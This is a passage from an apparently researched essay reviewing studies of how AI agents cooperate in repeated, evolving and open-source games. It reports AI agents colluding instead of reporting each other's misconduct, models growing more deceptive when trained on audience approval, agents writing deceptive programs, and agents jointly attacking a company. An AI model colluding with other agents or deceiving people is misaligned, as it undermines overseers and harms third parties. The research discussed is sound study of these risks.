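| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Agents that can read each other's code avoid one of the main obstacles to reciprocity. The first tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each new partner, but a FairBot loses nothing and earns 2 whenever it meets another FairBot, so a population of defectors is not stable against FairBots. Defectors can still invade a FairBot population indirectly, if unconditional cooperators drift in and come to exceed two thirds of it. PrudentBot prevents this drift because an unconditional cooperator earns −1 against it, while PrudentBots earn 2 from each other.

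Programs can also cooperate without proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes one that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations then ends after 1/ε steps on average. An opponent that cooperates with probability p gets b[ε + (1 − ε)p] − cp, which increases with p when:

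(1 − ε)b > c

This condition is wb > c, where w is now the chance of another simulation instead of another meeting. With b = 3 and c = 1, ε must be below two thirds, which is also the limit on forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat.

These results assume that each player can read the other's exact program, but today's AIs are not short programs that are easy to prove things about. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the best language models, AIs trained on large amounts of text, scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about game-playing code. But understanding a short program is much easier than predicting an AI's behaviour from the billions of numbers that determine it.

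Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could understand each other well enough to make binding deals, but that people could not take part. If so, such deals would help AIs cooperate with each other without giving them any reason to include us. They could also work against people who rely on AIs to report each other's misconduct. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that each AI in that situation may be tempted to report the other, and that mutual cooperation between them is collusion.

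## What AI agents do in repeated and evolving games

Most of today's AI agents run on language models. A researcher can describe a game to such a model in a prompt, ask for a move, report the other player's move and ask again. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in an early one-shot experiment, nearly double the human rate. But a high rate doesn't show why the model cooperated. A reciprocator should respond to its partner's behaviour and to the chance of meeting again, while an agent that cooperates out of habit will do much the same whatever the incentives.

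### When the game is likely to end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a game would end after each round. Most of their seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Everyone played everyone else, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the prompt, the researchers told the models the payoffs and the odds of another round, and instructed them to maximise their total score. The tournaments had five phases, and types that scored well in one phase received more copies in the next.

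The table compares the behaviour of the newer pair of models with what tit-for-tat and constant defection would earn, ignoring a limit of 30 rounds:

| Chance of ending after each round | Tit-for-tat against itself | Constant defection against tit-for-tat | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

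Only Gemini responded as the theory predicts. In the shortest games, it grew from two copies to 16, and the remaining eight players used suspicious tit-for-tat, which also opens by defecting. GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase. When games had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini did slightly better than Gemini, but a conventional program that used Bayes' rule to estimate its opponent's strategy did best.

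The models also had to explain each move. In the shortest games, 146 of 148 sampled explanations from Gemini mentioned how soon the game might end, compared with 3 of 10 from GPT-4o mini. In one of those three, GPT-4o mini cited the 75% chance that the game would end but still cooperated, giving building trust as the reason.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected who won. Small differences in score can also leave the population unchanged, because their rule multiplies a type's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounds the result. A type with two copies has to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or 13% below average to lose one. When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the population of newer models never changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation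 and exploitation, but rounding may explain much of it.

Forgiveness did less harm when most opponents were other language models. In a final tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, Claude 3 Haiku joined the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini models, and all three cooperated more than 92% of the time. After being exploited, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Although Claude was the most forgiving, it grew from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell from four to three.

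### Extortionate and generous partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with publicly available weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programs, some extortionate and some generous.

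Qwen cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The gap was 33 points for DeepSeek and 2 for Olmo. The instruction-tuned models cooperated about equally with both kinds of opponent, and Llama cooperated slightly more with extortionate ones. Llama was also 28 points more likely to cooperate after its opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated, which would make it easy for a cheat to take advantage of.

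A large gap does not mean that a model played well, because full cooperation is the best reply to both kinds of program. A perfect maximiser would show almost no gap in a long game. Jung and colleagues are measuring how closely the models resemble people, who resist extortion even at a loss. When the reasoning models refused extortion, both they and the extortioners ended up close to the payoff for mutual defection.

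Qwen's written reasoning shows one cause of its defections. It calculated that if the opponent cooperated with probability p, cooperating would earn 3p and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defecting is better for any p, but only if the move has no effect on later rounds. Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total. Qwen's gap rose from 53 points to 80. The same reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model they tried it on.

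Another experiment tested indirect reciprocity in single rounds against strangers, each with a public score for past cooperation. Reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the difference for instruction-tuned models was 37 points. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 points in instruction-tuned models. So the models responded to reputation, including their own, though the prompt stated exactly what the score meant and who would see it.

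### Strategies under selection

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models for whole strategies instead of single moves. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for every style of prompt, and a model from the same company turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs as in the tournaments above. Each player in a simulated population of 12 was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and picked a program of that kind at random for each match. The simulation copied high scorers more often than low scorers until all the players had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran it 500 times for each condition.

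With this method, a model that programs badly may appear to reason badly about cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed that problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for four models from Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the share of runs in which aggressive strategies took over when the prompt asked for strategies in plain game-theoretic terms. "Errors" means that 10% of moves were the opposite of what the program chose.

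| | Equal mix | Equal mix, errors | Two thirds aggressive | Two thirds aggressive, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If only chance mattered | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
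| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

Without errors, aggression usually lost even when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive. With GPT-5.4 Mini's payoffs, if everyone in that population plays everyone else, an aggressive player averages about 1.04 a round and a cooperative one about 1.58. Cooperative players earn little from aggressors, but they do better overall because they earn nearly 3 a round with each of the few partners who cooperate.

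Errors removed most of this advantage. In an equal mix, Qwen3-Max had the fewest aggressive takeovers without errors and the most with them. Among the Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively classes Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggression and DeepSeek and GLM as prone to it. In these figures, only Kimi remains resistant with errors.

Prompting also affected how often aggressive strategies took over an equal mix. The rate rose from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt disguised the game as a practical situation such as a trade negotiation, and from 2% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it criticised and rewrote its own strategies. But Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies were much less aggressive. They averaged 2.43 points a round against one another, compared with 1.00 before, so a population they took over would still cooperate most of the time.

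Zúñiga Bolívar reports a widespread cooperative bias, because cooperative strategies won more runs than either alternative in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. That count is fragile, partly because the cooperative and neutral strategies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash always cooperated with each other. Both therefore earned 3, and chance largely decided which took over, with cooperative strategies winning 49% of the runs and neutral ones 48%. The same drift between variants with equal payoffs occurs when unconditional cooperators mix with tit-for-tat players. For the Chinese models, the count was six of 12, and it rose to nine when a different model rewrote the code for about a tenth of the strategies. Every change in which type won the most runs was between cooperative and neutral, while the share of aggressive takeovers moved by at most four percentage points.

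The share of aggressive takeovers measures how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its cooperative ones. It doesn't measure whether the model is inclined to cooperate, because the prompt specified which attitude to write for. In long games with few errors, the selfish strategies mostly lost, which counts against a simple version of Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AIs. The results also give little reason to sort models by country. Starting from an equal mix, aggressive strategies took over in an average of 5% of runs for both the Chinese and the Western models, and the differences within each group were larger.

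### Rivalry between teams

A theory of human cooperation holds that repeated meetings and competition between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. Tonini and Galke looked for the same effect in three models of about 14 billion parameters. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either as individuals, against members of a rival team only, or against everyone while belonging to teams of three. They repeated each condition five times. These were the average rates of cooperation:

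| Model | Individuals | Rival team only | Teams, playing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models fit the theory, but the goal stated in the prompt also changed between conditions. Individuals were told to seek the highest personal score, while members of teams that played everyone were told to seek the highest group and personal score. Under the payoffs in the prompt, cooperating with a teammate who cooperates earns the team 6 instead of 5, and cooperating with one who defects earns it 5 instead of 2, so a player who cares about the team's total faces no dilemma with a teammate.

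Cooperation also rose in first rounds, when agents did not know whom they were facing. But two of each agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so the new goal could explain part of this rise too. The experiment had no selection between generations, so it could not show whether rivalry would cause cooperative agents to spread. A fairer test would keep the stated goal the same and change only whom the agents play and which groups survive.

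### Agents that read each other's programs

In program equilibrium, programs can cooperate by reading their opponents' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested how a language model uses this ability. It gave each copy of Kimi-K2 one of three goals: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it using deception where this would help. In each of ten stages, an agent studied its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's new program while playing. Each pairing had ten runs.

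Only agents told to use deception often wrote feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead the other side. These agents did not score much higher than their opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents soon stopped relying on code inspection and wrote simpler programs, mostly variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves.

The study then fed the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix would determine which type took over. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 by taking a coin of its own colour, and its opponent loses 2 if the player takes one of the opponent's. In this game, plain payoff-maximisers replaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

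One possible reason is that a simple reciprocal strategy is much easier to write for the prisoner's dilemma than for a moving grid. Kimi-K2's training data probably also included a lot about tit-for-tat. Either way, stable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry over to a less familiar game. The analysis covers only three types, all based on one model, and a fourth type might invade any of these populations.

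### Contributing whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

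If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better by reaching the target only when p is above one half. When p is zero, contributing only reduces the contributor's savings.

Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk above zero, and four of the five gave even when there was no risk. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account", told the models that the group must reach the target and hinted at an equal split. Neutral wording did not reduce contributions at zero risk. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered lowered contributions at zero risk for most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and its equal share at high risk.

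Huynh and colleagues asked the models separately whether contributing or giving nothing would earn more on average. Several answered correctly at different levels of risk but contributed about the same amount at each level, so ignorance does not fully explain their choices. A correct description of the best strategy is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow it, which also makes the explanations in the Gemini and GPT-4o mini tournaments harder to interpret.

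The models adapted little to their partners either. When five scripted partners always gave nothing, the group could not reach the 120-unit target, and when they always gave 4 units a round, the group would reach it without the model's help. Contributing nothing was the best response in both cases, but no model did so consistently. Two models kept contributing even after the outcome was certain.

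Exact contributions also left no room for error. If five players give 20 each and the sixth skips its last payment of 2, the pool reaches only 118. At p = 0.9, the five can then expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. If the sixth had made that payment, all six would have kept 20.

This example also explains the results when Huynh and colleagues simulated selection among the models. In a population of six, everyone sits at the same table, so success depends only on doing better than one's neighbours. The sixth player has the highest score even though it has ruined the group, and selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that formed tables at random, players who always gave an equal share could earn 20 at other tables, so they benefited from the success of their groups. At moderate and high risk, selection favoured the model that played this way.

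### Winning an audience by lying

None of these games tested whether agents tell the truth to people. Batu El and James Zou came closer in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which small language models competed to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience played by another language model. El and Zou trained the competing models on the audience's reactions and compared their output before and after training.

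| Task | Gain in success | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

Deception rose along with success in all three tasks, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The reported increases are relative, so they don't show how common deception became. If two posts in 100 had contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6% would bring the number to about six. The increases also don't show how much of the extra success came from false claims, since training may have improved the writing in other ways.

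The experiment did not penalise deception. Advisers who fear losing later fees have a reason to stay honest only if clients may discover a lie. The simulated customers chose between pitches but never received the product, so they had no way to discover one. The audience also could not learn to distrust the writers, as receivers do in the sender-receiver games, because only the writers could change.

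El and Zou's result is therefore good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest when the audience can't check its claims. It offers little evidence about a seller with regular customers. Reputation did influence the models that Jung and colleagues tested, but future opponents saw only whether a model had cooperated or defected, and nobody could lie. An experiment could combine the two designs by letting customers discover a fixed share of false claims and switch sellers. If reputation protects honesty in these models, deception should fall as that share rises.

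### From games to deployed agents

A result for one model may not hold for its successor. With an aggressive majority and no errors, aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs for ChatGPT-4o in the earlier study whose method Zúñiga Bolívar followed, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The figure for Claude fell from 36% to 12% between versions 3.5 and 4.6. Rankings of companies also change. In an experiment on indirect reciprocity with older models, Claude cooperated most and OpenAI's model least, but GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated most among the four newer Western models.

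The prompts also give the agent the payoffs, usually the goal and sometimes the exact chance of another round. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to find out for itself what each side stands to gain and whether they will deal again. If a delivery is late, it must decide whether the supplier cheated or a lorry broke down. A model could apply w > c/b perfectly in a game and still misjudge w, c and b in a real negotiation.

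A language model also loses nothing when its copies die out in a simulation, and its developer need not change it. In practice, developers choose which models to keep and how to train them based on sales, usefulness and safety, as well as success against other agents. Training on an audience's approval resembles this selection more closely than a tournament does, because it changes the model itself.

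These games also leave out people whom cooperation might harm. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. An agent that returned every favour from its fellow agents could score perfectly in a prisoner's dilemma and still take part in a similar attack. A test to detect this would need to include a third party who could be harmed, such as a buyer who pays more if two sellers' agents cooperate.
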